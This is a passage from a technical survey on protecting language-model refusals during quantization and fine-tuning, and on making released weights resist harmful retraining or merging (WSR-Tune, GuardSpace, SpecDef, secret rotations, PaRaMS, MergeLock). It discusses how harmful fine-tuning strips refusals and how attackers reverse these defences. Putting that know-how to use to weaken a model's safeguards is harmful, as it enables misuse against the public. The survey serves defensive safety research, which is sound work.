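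CAQ comes closest to testing selective protection. It learns rotations and scales that leave the full-precision outputs unchanged, choosing them to preserve the effects of chat and safety training. Its loss pulls the quantized model's predictions towards the chat model's. It also pushes them away from the original pretrained model's on the 500 tokens where the chat and pretrained models disagree most.

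Compared with OSTQuant, which uses the same kinds of transformation, CAQ raised the safety score by 2.6 points on LLaMA3.1-8B, 0.8 on LLaMA2-7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. General accuracy changed by +0.2, −1.1 and −0.6 points, respectively. Part of the gain on LLaMA3.1-8B may be luck, because the safety score moved unevenly between 58.1 and 60.1 as Wee and colleagues varied the strength of the push, and they reported the setting with the highest score. CAQ also chose its transformations using Wikipedia text, so the experiment doesn't show how much a developer could gain by choosing them using harmful requests.

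During quantization, *Q-realign* (2026) preserves the model's activations on harmless inputs and pushes its activations on malicious inputs further from those on harmless ones. This deliberately changes how the model processes malicious inputs, so the method does more than choose among equivalent weights.

Equivalent weights all give the same margin between refusing and complying, so choosing among them cannot widen a small margin. For example, suppose a model's score for starting a refusal is 0.1 higher than its score for starting a compliant reply. If noise in the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model switches to compliance about 31% of the time. Halving the noise lowers this to 16%. Widening the margin to 0.4 with the original noise would lower it to about 2%, but would require changing the model's function.

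Liu and colleagues tried to make refusals more robust by changing the function the model computes. They first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of further safety training, which lowered its attack success rate, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, from 10.7% to 6.7% at full precision and from 21.0% to 9.0% with 4-bit weights. The training also lowered accuracy on general tasks by 1.2 points.

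They then added ten steps that estimated the gradient from the loss at randomly perturbed weights. The 4-bit rate fell to 6.7%, while the full-precision rate stayed the same. This further drop is seven requests out of 300, which could easily be chance, since even 8-bit rounding can change several percent of verdicts. The extra steps also made no difference under weight noise with σ = 2. The evidence is stronger for the gain from the ordinary safety training.

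## Protecting safety during cooperative fine-tuning

Many people who fine-tune a model want it to stay safe, but even harmless training data can weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Choosing the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data reduced the rate after fine-tuning only to 52.7%.

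This also damaged the model's general capabilities, lowering its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training a low-rank adapter on 100 examples did much less damage and left the attack success rate at 2.4%. Training the adapter on 5,000 examples raised the attack success rate to 44.8%, although MMLU fell only to 65.3%.

Poor training settings cause some of the loss of safety during fine-tuning. According to *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% without hurting performance on the task. A special method for preserving safety therefore has to beat well-tuned ordinary training.

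### Freezing combinations of weights

Freezing the weights that matter most for refusals and training the rest may not preserve refusals if they depend on combinations of weights. Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. On harmful prompts its input is always (1, 1), so it outputs 2, and the model needs this output to refuse. On the new task the input is (1, −1), and training has to raise the output from 0 to 1.

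If we freeze w₁, training has to lower w₂ to 0, and the output on harmful prompts falls from 2 to 1. If we freeze the sum w₁ + w₂ instead and train the difference, the weights become 1.5 and 0.5. The neuron then gives the right output on the new task and still outputs 2 on harmful prompts.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, developed a method called WSR-Tune that looks for such combinations. It treats each weight matrix W as follows:

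1. Run the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and record the vector that enters W at each token. These vectors are the columns of a matrix H.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ, the covariance of the activations (without subtracting their mean). These are the same kind of ranked, perpendicular directions that SliceGPT uses, and together they form the columns of a matrix U.
3. Rewrite the weights in this basis as W̃ = WU. Because UUᵀ is the identity, W = W̃Uᵀ, and the layer computes the same function as before.
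4. Score each entry of W̃ by the size of the gradient of the safety loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the refusals, added up over the safety examples.
5. Freeze the highest-scoring entries, by default 10% of each matrix, and train the others on the new task.

In the two-weight example, the first eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, so the first new coefficient is the sum of the weights divided by √2. The basis and the choice of frozen entries stay the same throughout training. Afterwards, multiplying W̃ by Uᵀ converts the coefficients back to ordinary weights, so the finished model runs no slower than usual.

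This is a reparameterization of each matrix, not a weight symmetry of the network. QuaRot's merged rotations must cancel between layers, which activation functions often prevent. Here the training software undoes each rotation within the same matrix, so any rotation is allowed.

The score depends on the scale of the neurons because it uses only the gradient. If we multiply a gated channel's up-projection weights by 10 and divide its down-projection weights by 10, the function doesn't change, but the up-projection gradients become ten times smaller. WSR-Tune might then leave those weights unfrozen. Multiplying each gradient by its weight, as Wei and colleagues did in their pruning study, would avoid this problem in the up-projection.

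### Results on safety and task accuracy

Kim and colleagues first compared the two bases on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning (lower is safer), averaged over plain harmful requests and three automatic methods for writing jailbreaks.

| Weights frozen | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.84 |
| 10%, original basis | 33.95 |
| 30%, original basis | 21.44 |
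| 50%, original basis | 18.43 |
| 10%, new basis | 14.67 |

Freezing a tenth of the coefficients in the new basis protected refusals better than freezing half of the original weights.

The next table covers six chat models. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on the new task, both in percent. The task was competition mathematics (MATH) for the two Llama-3 models and GSM8K for the others. WSR-LoRA is a version of the method for low-rank adapters.

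| Model | All weights trained | WSR-Tune | LoRA | WSR-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.78 / 41.17 | 6.90 / 38.99 | 25.86 / 36.16 | 7.42 / 33.45 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.04 / 45.94 | 1.35 / 49.58 | 21.59 / 48.60 | 3.00 / 44.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.65 / 21.52 | 6.40 / 22.38 | 8.23 / 24.80 | 6.76 / 25.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.28 / 12.12 | 5.62 / 13.70 | 5.82 / 25.30 | 4.18 / 24.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.62 / 67.32 | 2.68 / 70.81 | 3.11 / 71.19 | 3.00 / 73.54 |
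| Gemma-2-9B | 5.37 / 69.75 | 4.99 / 70.81 | 12.92 / 70.74 | 5.20 / 70.81 |

WSR-Tune made every model safer than ordinary training of all the weights did, and it reduced accuracy only on Llama-2-7B. The safety gains were large on the Llama-2 models and mostly small on the newer ones, which had less safety to lose in this test.

On Llama-3.1-8B, though, a plain LoRA adapter was nearly as safe as WSR-Tune and almost twice as accurate. Training all the weights seems to have been a poor choice for that model and task, so outperforming it there is weak evidence for WSR-Tune. For someone who would have used an adapter anyway, the relevant comparison is between LoRA and WSR-LoRA, in the last two columns. WSR-LoRA was safer on all six models, but it lowered accuracy on three of them by 1.3 to 3.8 points.

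An adapter normally starts at zero, so it contains nothing to protect. WSR-LoRA therefore moves the largest singular components of the existing weight matrix into the adapter and freezes what remains. It then rewrites the adapter's input factor in the new basis and freezes 30% of the entries in each factor. This protects less strictly than WSR-Tune does, because the model uses the product of the two factors, and training can still change that product by changing the entries that the frozen ones are multiplied by.

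On Llama-2-7B-Chat, WSR-Tune also lowered the attack success rate after training on other tasks, from 7.77% to 5.45% for medical questions, from 20.64% to 11.29% for science questions, and from 14.45% to 5.23% for news classification. These figures come from searching replies for refusal phrases. When a language model was used to judge the replies after GSM8K training, the improvement was similar, from 17.64% to 7.44%.

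Computing the basis for this model took about 9.5 minutes on one B200 GPU, and the fine-tuning took 39 minutes. WSR-LoRA needed about a third of the total time.

### How much the new basis contributes

As an earlier section showed, a rotation alone changes neither the function nor the steps of plain gradient descent, so any benefit must come from freezing. If we freeze the entry in row i and column j of W̃, row i of the original matrix cannot move in the direction of the jth eigenvector. With 10% of the entries frozen, these restrictions involve 99.9% of the original weights, but nearly all of those weights can still change in some combination with others.

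Kim and colleagues checked how selective the restrictions are, with examples that were not used to choose them. In the original basis, the frozen entries covered 32% of the activations' squared length on safety examples and 29% on mathematics problems, so they were barely selective. In the new basis, they were more selective, at 53% and 36%, but the frozen directions still matter for mathematics.

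The ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat supports the new basis less strongly than the first comparison does, because most of the benefit came from freezing weights. Freezing 10% of the original weights, chosen by the same score, lowered the attack success rate from 20.78% to 9.17%. Freezing 10% of the weights in the new basis lowered it to 6.90%, with accuracy 1.4 points lower.

The remaining difference of 2.3 points could be largely chance, since all these results come from one random seed. Another experiment gives an idea of the noise. Kim and colleagues repeated the training after reordering each matrix's output coordinates and flipping some of their signs. In exact arithmetic this changes neither which weights the method freezes nor the steps Adam takes, so the result should have been identical, but the attack success rate was 8.38% instead of 6.90%. The rate also varied erratically with the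 amount of safety data used to compute the basis, rising to 8.79% with half the data and falling to 6.08% with a quarter.

Noise of that size can't explain the drop from 33.95% to 14.67% in the first comparison. The new basis probably helped a lot on that model, and perhaps only a little on the chat model.

The optimizer complicates this further, because Kim and colleagues trained with AdamW, whose steps depend on the basis. Freezing only 1% of the coefficients in the new basis gave an attack success rate of 6.82%, no worse than freezing 10%. This may be because refusals in this model depend on very few coefficients, or because AdamW does less damage in the new basis even with nothing frozen. The paper doesn't include a run with the new basis and no frozen weights, which would distinguish between these explanations.

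### Constraining the updates directly

A fine-tuner can impose similar restrictions without rewriting the weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, also compute the covariance of activations on harmful prompts. Their method, GuardSpace, then inserts a projection P into the adapter, so the layer uses W′ + BAP, where W′ is frozen. P keeps only the directions orthogonal to the recorded activations. For any recorded activation h, BAPh is therefore zero whatever B and A are, so training can't change the layer's output on those prompts.

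In the two-weight example, P would keep only the direction (1, −1). In WSR-Tune's basis, GuardSpace's projection blocks whole columns of W̃, while WSR-Tune picks individual entries. Blocking whole columns gives a stronger guarantee on the sampled prompts, but it leaves fewer directions for learning the task as those prompts become more varied.

GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of the weights that matter least on harmful prompts. After training on GSM8K with GuardSpace, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 3.6% of the time and solved 28.0% of the problems. With AsFT, which penalizes updates that depart from the direction of the original safety training, the figures were 14.4% and 26.0%.

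Another approach is to check safety at every step. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, keep a set of safe replies and aim to let at most 5% of them become noticeably less likely than before. Each training step moves the weights in the direction

d = −∇L − λ∇g,

where L is the loss on the new task and g measures how far the model is over the limit. If the ordinary step is acceptable, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is just large enough to make it acceptable. The method looks for the shortest such correction, and a rotation doesn't change lengths, so a new basis would make no difference to it.

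Entesari and Fazlyab tested this on 1,000 training examples, half of them harmful, as could happen when a company trains a model on a customer's data. The table gives results for Qwen-3.5-4B, and the last two rows are averages over three seeds. SST-2 is a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative.

| Model | GSM8K: harmful replies / accuracy (%) | SST-2: harmful replies / accuracy (%) |
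|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0 / 17.0 | 35.0 / 94.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7 / 63.3 | 54.6 / 97.3 |
| With the safety limit | 36.0 / 26.7 | 34.0 / 95.7 |

The limit kept the model about as safe as it had been before fine-tuning. It reduced learning only slightly on the easy task, but on mathematics it prevented most of the improvement the model could have made. Each step also took about twice as long.

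Rechecking may be worth the time, because the directions that matter for safety can change during training. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first step avoids every safety-sensitive direction, because the curvature of the task loss can bend the training path towards those directions. Under their assumptions, which include a perfectly aligned starting model, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to t² early in training, where t is the training time. The damage to safety grows with the square of that movement, so at least in proportion to t⁴. If the damage is exactly proportional to t⁴, doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

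The theorem describes training without constraints, but WSR-Tune enforces its restrictions at every step, so the model can't drift in the frozen directions. However, changes to the other weights also change the activations that reach later layers, and refusals may come to depend on directions that WSR-Tune left free.

A much simpler remedy is to repair the model after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Fine-tuning seems to override refusals without erasing what they depend on. In one of the fine-tuned models, replacing the final layer's activations with those from before fine-tuning restored 97% of the original preference for starting a reply with a refusal.

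Mixing safety examples into the training data is a similar precaution, and it can be combined with WSR-Tune. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding safety examples alone gave an attack success rate of 13.55%. Combining them with WSR-Tune lowered the rate to 9.53% and slightly raised accuracy. WSR-Tune without the safety examples had the lowest rate, 6.90%.

All these methods work only if whoever runs the training cooperates. WSR-Tune does not change the released model. A developer could publish the basis and the list of frozen coefficients along with the weights, but they provide no protection if a fine-tuner ignores them.

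## Making released weights harder to fine-tune

Developers can choose which of the many equivalent settings of a model's weights to publish. This choice matters because they can't make anyone use a safe fine-tuning method after release. The methods in this section keep the model's outputs the same but make its weights respond badly to training, editing or merging. This is the opposite of the goal in earlier sections, which was to find settings that tolerate change well.

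### Why high curvature obstructs training

The most thoroughly tested of these methods is spectral deformation, or SpecDef. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues (2025) presented it as a lock on all further training. They compared it to digital rights management, which restricts the copying of films and music, and discussed the laws against breaking such locks.

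In a longer 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow training. A developer could trap the optimizer at a bad minimum, start it far from any good solution, or raise the curvature. Bad minima are rare and hard to find, and a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks, so raising the curvature is the remaining option.

As the one-neuron example showed, gradient descent can diverge at learning rates above 2/L, where L is the largest curvature. Standard theory gives an upper bound on the number of steps needed. This bound grows with L² for gradient descent and with √L for Nesterov's accelerated method, which is optimal among methods that use only gradients. Multiplying L by 100 therefore multiplies the bound by 10,000 for gradient descent and by 10 for Nesterov's method. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that any particular run will be slow, so the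 experiments matter more than the formulas.

Learning rates also have a practical minimum. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about 10⁻⁶. If high curvature pushes the largest stable rate below this minimum, ordinary fine-tuning has no usable learning rate.

### Enlarging singular values

A matrix's largest singular value is the most by which it can stretch any vector. Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature can be bounded from below using this number. Some blocks of the Hessian H are products of three matrices, A, W and C, where W is one of the network's weight matrices, and A and C depend on the data and the other layers. For such a block,

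σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂.

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two matrices, and the angles measure how far the main directions of the three matrices are from lining up. With everything else fixed, multiplying W's largest singular value by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 1,000. If the directions are perpendicular, a cosine is zero and the bound is uninformative. In a toy attention network, raising the value matrix's largest singular value from 10 to 1,000 raised the top curvature from about 12 to about 1,400.

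Stretching a matrix on its own would ruin the model, so SpecDef adds a second matrix that reverses the stretch:

1. Write the chosen matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions they belong to.
2. Multiply the k largest singular values by a number α. This gives a new list Σ̃ and a new matrix W′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ.
3. Insert a layer M = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ straight after W′. It divides the same k directions by α and leaves the others alone.

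The product MW′ equals W, so the outputs stay the same. But M now receives enormous inputs along k directions, so a tiny change in its weights changes the output enormously. For example, a single weight of 1 becomes a weight of 10,000 followed by one of 0.0001. The two-weight curvature formula from the fine-tuning section gives a maximum stable learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for this pair.

Because this extra layer changes the architecture, SpecDef is not strictly a weight symmetry of the original network.

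In the standard design, SpecDef enlarges the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen matrices. For language models, it selects them from the attention value and output matrices and the MLP gate matrices. The computation takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters.

### Tests on language models

Rosati and colleagues ran their main test on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from which an unlearning method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. They trained the model on WMDP's biology questions at five learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. They stopped each run when accuracy on held-out questions passed 60% or when the model collapsed. They defined collapse as a doubling of the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

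Collapse counts as a successful defence because an attacker wants a working model. A low number of steps can therefore mean either that the attacker succeeded quickly or that the model collapsed quickly. The checks came every ten steps, so ten is the lowest possible number.

Without SpecDef, the model relearned the material in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, every run at all five rates had collapsed by the first check, with accuracy between 17% and 20%. The model had started at 20.4%, and guessing would give about 25%. None of the earlier defences in the same comparison worked at every learning rate.

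The deformation itself barely affected the model's performance. At multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and one billion, scores on five benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, and sometimes they rose.

Refusals were harder to protect than unlearning. The next table covers fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions and answers. Each cell gives the average number of steps before the run stopped, the share of replies that a classifier then judged harmful, and how many of the three runs collapsed.

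| Learning rate | Unprotected | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 293 / 62% / none | 33 / 67% / some | 13 / 62% / some | 10 / 4% / all |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63 / 65% / none | 13 / 62% / some | 10 / 27% / some | 10 / 3% / all |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 / 75% / none | 10 / 25% / some | 10 / 16% / all | 10 / 3% / all |

Only a multiplier of one million made every run collapse at every rate. The harmfulness figures for collapsed runs are unreliable because the classifier sometimes labels broken, repetitive text as harmful.

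The outcome also depends on which matrices are chosen at random. When the experiment was repeated with a new random selection, α = 10,000 was enough to make every run collapse. Rosati and colleagues also deformed one matrix at a time. Deforming an attention value or output matrix kept harmful replies to 6% or less at each depth they tried, while deforming an MLP up-projection in the middle or late part of the model left harmful replies at about 55%. A developer who chose the matrices deliberately could probably use a smaller multiplier.

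All of these runs used learning rates at which the unprotected model trains well. The deformed model has different curvature, so it may train well at other learning rates, and the results are best read as protection against standard recipes. Rosati and colleagues similarly distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, from security, where somebody is. They recommend SpecDef only for safety and prove that an informed attacker can undo it, as the next section explains.

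### A larger model and an image generator

On GPT-OSS-20B, the attack trained low-rank adapters instead of the full weights. Without protection, the model gave harmful replies to more than 60% of the test questions after 193 to 580 steps. With α = 1,000, all runs collapsed at the highest of three learning rates, but only some collapsed at the other two. With α = 10,000, every run collapsed at all three learning rates.

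The image tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, from which an earlier method had erased nudity. On a fixed set of prompts, the original model's images set off a nudity detector 346 times and the erased model's 59 times. Training an adapter on the erased model raised the count to 311. IMMA, an earlier defence against such retraining, limited it to 128. The table shows the count after the same retraining with SpecDef, averaged over three seeds.

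| Matrices deformed | α = 100 | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 371 | 408 | 313 |
| 5 | 420 | 230 | 271 |
| 25 | 332 | 138 | 0 |
| 48 | 335 | 0 | 0 |

Modifying five matrices, the standard number for language models, gave little protection here at any multiplier. Complete protection required modifying 25 matrices or all 48 in the model's cross-attention layers, where the text prompt influences the image. In a related test, the goal was to restore an erased Van Gogh style. Protection succeeded at α = 10,000 in the sense that every generated image was black.

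### Moderate multipliers can help the attacker

With the wrong multiplier, SpecDef makes harmful fine-tuning faster. In the language-model table, the share of harmful replies passed 60% after 293 steps without protection, and after an average of 33 steps across three runs with a multiplier of α = 1,000. At least one of those three runs had collapsed, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

A second experiment shows the speed-up without any collapse. RepNoise is an earlier defence designed to scramble a model's internal representations of harmful material. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a RepNoise model gave harmful replies to only 10% of questions after 2,597 training steps. After SpecDef with α = 1,000, the same training raised the figure to 71% in 40 steps.

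The single-weight example suggests why. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, so at a rate of 10⁻⁶ it changes the output of the pair (1, 1) by 0.0002%. It changes the output of the pair (1,000, 0.001) by 0.1%, which is 500 times as much but still small enough to be stable. At a multiplier of one million, the first step would double the output.

Optimizers that adapt to curvature follow the same pattern. With Muon at its highest tested learning rate, the biology model relearned in 316 steps without protection and in 140 with α = 1,000. At α = 100,000, every Muon run collapsed. Sophia and AdaHessian, which also adapt to curvature, failed at lower values of α.

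Rosati and colleagues say that small multipliers aren't meant to provide resistance, and recommend testing each model to find a multiplier that does. But the right value depends on the model, the learning rate, the optimizer and the choice of matrices. A developer who sets it too low may make the released model easier to misuse than before.

### What SpecDef costs

The inserted matrix M is square, with one row for each output of the layer it follows. In Llama-3.1-8B, that means about 1 million extra parameters for a value matrix, 17 million for an output matrix and 206 million for a gate matrix. Deforming five randomly chosen layers could therefore add almost nothing to the parameter count or increase it by more than a tenth. Deforming every layer of SmolLM2, a small language model, increased it from 360 million to 876 million parameters.

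The lock also blocks legitimate training, including training that would strengthen the model's refusals, because the high curvature affects every task. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future methods could align the enlarged singular values only with harmful data.

### Resistance to training costs tolerance of noise

Deformed models also fail when quantized. Rosati and colleagues tried quantization as an attack and report, without giving figures, that it immediately destroyed numerical stability. They count this in SpecDef's favour because attackers can't use quantization to get around the defence. But it also affects the many people who quantize open models simply to run them on cheaper hardware.

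A two-by-two example shows what goes wrong. Suppose W is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and SpecDef stretches the direction (1, 1) by 10,000. Then

W′ = [5000.5, 4999.5; 4999.5, 5000.5] and M = [0.50005, −0.49995; −0.49995, 0.50005],

with a semicolon between the rows. Their product is still the identity. If we round each matrix to 8-bit integers with one scale per matrix, all four entries of W′ become equal, and the entries of M become equal apart from their signs. The product of the rounded matrices is zero, so the layer outputs zero for every input.

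Rounding in floating-point formats can also damage the model. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 4999.5 and 5000.5 round to the same number. SpecDef stretches mixtures of neurons, which adds very large numbers to the small differences that carry the rest of the layer's information, so rounding can erase those differences. Rescaling a single neuron wouldn't cause this problem, because it doesn't change relative errors. A developer who uses SpecDef has to check the model at the precision people will use.

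Rescaling weights to make them harder to fine-tune conflicts directly with balancing them. In the one-neuron network uv, absolute weight noise of variance σ² causes output noise of variance σ²(u² + v²), and the largest stable learning rate is 2/(u² + v²). Their product is always 2σ², so a rescaling that makes the largest stable rate a thousand times smaller also makes the output noise variance a thousand times larger. Balanced weights give the least output noise and the largest stable learning rate.

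In a large network, the trade-off between resisting fine-tuning and tolerating noise needn't be exact, because noise spreads over all the weights while fine-tuning follows particular directions. Rosati and colleagues propose restricting the high curvature to harmful data, which might spare the model's ordinary abilities. But the model's responses to harmful prompts, including its refusals, would then be the most sensitive to disturbance. Rounding the weights could remove those refusals even if they resist retraining.

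### Hiding the coordinates in which edits are simple

A secret change of coordinates could obstruct some edits without raising the curvature. In *Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 MIT course report, Choi proposes that a developer apply a random weight symmetry before release and keep it as a key. Everyone can run the model, but anyone without the key has to edit it in scrambled coordinates. People with the key can undo the symmetry, make a simple edit and reapply the symmetry.

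Choi defines the goal as a game. A challenger releases the scrambled weights and names a task, such as changing a particular behaviour. An editor with the key completes the task at some cost, measured for example by the number of parameters changed. An adversary without the key may use only a stated family of edits, up to a stated budget, and wins by reaching a required score. The protection is the ratio of the two costs:

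(lowest cost without the key) / (lowest cost with the key).

The ratio depends on which edits the adversary may use, so released weights can be well protected against one editing method and unprotected against another.

The main theorem concerns a linear network BAx with d hidden features. The developer draws a random rotation R and releases RA and BRᵀ, which compute the same function. Now suppose a useful edit strengthens some features and weakens others. In the original coordinates, this is a diagonal matrix D, with one number per feature. In the released coordinates, the same edit is RDRᵀ, which generally has nonzero entries everywhere. If D is trace-free, meaning that its diagonal entries add up to zero, then on average only

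2/(d + 2)

of the edit's squared size remains on the diagonal. That is the most an adversary can capture by adjusting the released features one at a time. For 128 features it is 1.5%, and for 4,096 it is 0.05%.

To derive the formula, let s₁, …, s_d be the entries of D. Each diagonal entry of RDRᵀ is a weighted average Σ sₐxₐ², where x is a random unit vector. The average of xₐ⁴ is 3/(d(d + 2)), and the average of xₐ²x_b² for a ≠ b is 1/(d(d + 2)). Because the sₐ sum to zero, each of the d diagonal entries has an average square of 2Σsₐ²/(d(d + 2)). If D were not trace-free, part of the edit would scale all features equally, and no rotation could hide that part.

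Choi extends the idea to edits confined to one block of features, such as an attention head. If the secret rotation mixes H equal blocks thoroughly, an adversary who edits the released blocks separately should capture about 1/H of the change, or about 3% with 32 blocks. Simulations with random rotations matched both predictions.

The rotation spreads an edit across many coordinates but, as Choi notes, doesn't change its rank. Multiplying a low-rank matrix by invertible matrices leaves its rank the same, so an adversary can still make the edit with a low-rank adapter. Suppose the edit adjusts eight of 4,096 features. Someone with the key needs to set only eight numbers, while a rank-8 adapter trained without it has about 66,000. That is over 8,000 times as many, but people routinely train adapters of that size.

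This matters for refusals because low-rank edits can remove them, as the pruning experiments discussed earlier showed. Harmful fine-tuning with adapters doesn't require the released coordinates to be simple either.

Real transformers also restrict the key more than the linear model does. Attention's exact symmetries can't mix heads, so an edit to one head stays within that head, and the MLP's neurons can't be rotated at all. The residual stream and the value-output pairs are more promising places for a secret rotation, but Choi didn't test the idea on a real transformer.

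Choi also considers invertible matrices that stretch as well as rotate. Like SpecDef, these can make training from the released weights badly conditioned. They need no extra layer when placed between two linear maps. The model can still represent the adversary's edit, but the adversary may need more steps, more tuning or a better optimizer to find it.

### Preventing merging

Scrambled coordinates obstruct model merging far more than they obstruct fine-tuning, at least when the person merging doesn't expect them. Merging combines several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model without further training. Task arithmetic, a common method, subtracts the pretrained weights from each copy, sums the differences and adds a multiple of the sum to the pretrained weights. It works because fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so each weight still plays a similar role in every copy.

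A weight symmetry breaks that correspondence. The neurons (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both output x for a positive input x, but averaging their weights gives (5.5, 0.55), which outputs about 3x.

Wei, Yu and Sakuma (*Disrupting Model Merging*, 2025) used this effect to stop people from copying a model's skills without permission. Their method, PaRaMS, reorders the MLP's neurons to move their weights as far as possible from the pretrained ones, and multiplies attention's coordinates by random factors that cancel. They protected a Llama 2 model trained to classify emotions in text and merged it with one trained to follow instructions. Accuracy at classifying emotions fell from 97.6% to 21.4%. When they merged only low-rank adapters, it fell less, from 96.1% to 52.7%.

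The unmerged model's accuracy stayed at 99.8%, but independent random factors for queries and keys are not an exact symmetry in Llama 2 because it uses RoPE. Coordinates that RoPE rotates together would need to share a factor for the symmetry to be exact.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, replaced the simple factors with random invertible matrices, a different one for each attention head. Their method, MergeLock, also lets the developer give authorized users the matrices as a key. They fine-tuned image classifiers on eight datasets and merged them in pairs. For pairs that included the classifier for SUN397, a set of scene photographs, average accuracy was 78.1% without protection, 5.9% with PaRaMS and 3.8% with MergeLock.

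The two methods differed much more when Wang and colleagues tried to realign the weights before merging. Accuracy returned to 77.8% with PaRaMS but only to 5.4% with MergeLock. This was a fairly weak test of MergeLock, because the realignment used against it could only rotate the attention weights, and MergeLock also stretches them. The classifiers also don't use position rotation in their attention, so MergeLock could transform the weights in more ways without changing the outputs than it could in a model with RoPE.

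Blocking merges could matter for safety, because somebody might merge a capable model with a harmful one to weaken the capable model's refusals. However, these experiments measured only task accuracy, not refusals. An attacker who can't merge two models can still fine-tune one of them, and reordering neurons doesn't slow fine-tuning.

Such methods rewrite the weights of a whole model. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) argues that they therefore don't suit developers who release only an adapter, and instead studies how the loss responds when merging rescales an update. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) gives up exact equivalence and perturbs the weights while roughly preserving performance on the original task.

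PaRaMS offers little protection once the person merging the models knows about it. In a test that combined a protected classifier of house numbers with six other models, protection reduced average accuracy from 84.1% to 7.1%, but someone who knew about it could bring accuracy back up to 80.3%. Wei and colleagues then set a random 10% of the protected model's weights to zero, which limited the recovered accuracy to 64.4% but lowered the protected model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later showed in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* that people can circumvent this whole family of defences, because the protected weights still closely resemble the public pretrained model once the scrambling is removed.

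## Why exact symmetries can be reversed, and what other defences cost

The main objection to protecting a model by choosing among equivalent weights is that anyone who downloads the model can rescale or rotate its weights as easily as the developer can. Whichever weights the developer publishes, an attacker can switch to different ones without changing the model's outputs.

### Known symmetries are easy to recognize

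*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) argues that two kinds of symmetry can be reversed. If a developer makes a ReLU layer hard to train by shrinking its incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing ones, the mismatch is visible in the sizes of the weights, and rebalancing them removes it. If a developer inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear maps, the product of the maps stays the same, so a standard factorization of that product gives weights that don't depend on the developer's matrix. All the known symmetries follow simple patterns like these, so reversing them takes very little computation compared with fine-tuning.

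A severe rescaling may not stop even an attacker who doesn't notice it. Sakamoto and colleagues trained two 64-by-64 matrices so that their product matched a target. They prove that multiplying one matrix by a and dividing the other by a makes the condition number grow at least in proportion to a⁴, which is 100 million for a = 100. With that rescaling, plain gradient descent diverged at two of three learning rates and stalled at the third, but Adam converged at all three, though more slowly.

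The argument is weaker against secret coordinates. A standard factorization removes harmful stretching, but it doesn't restore the basis in which the developer's edits were simple. If the original features had no recognizable pattern, such as many zeros, the released weights may contain nothing that identifies the secret rotation, but fine-tuning doesn't require the original basis.

### Searching for weights that are hard to train

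A developer could try to avoid reversible formulas by using optimization to search for weights that compute nearly the same function but resist training. Sakamoto and colleagues call this self-defeating, because the developer must use optimization to find weights from which optimization fails.

They tested the idea on a two-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Starting from the trained weights, they minimized

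E − λΩ,

where E is the average squared change in the network's outputs and λ sets the strength of the reward Ω for moving towards weights that should be harder to train. In one version, Ω was the squared distance from the original weights, and in the other it was the trace of the Hessian. They tried 29 values of λ and three learning rates. No run reached a high Ω while preserving the original function, although simple rescaling produces weights that do both. Computing the trace over only the first layer, or over a random subset of the weights, didn't help.

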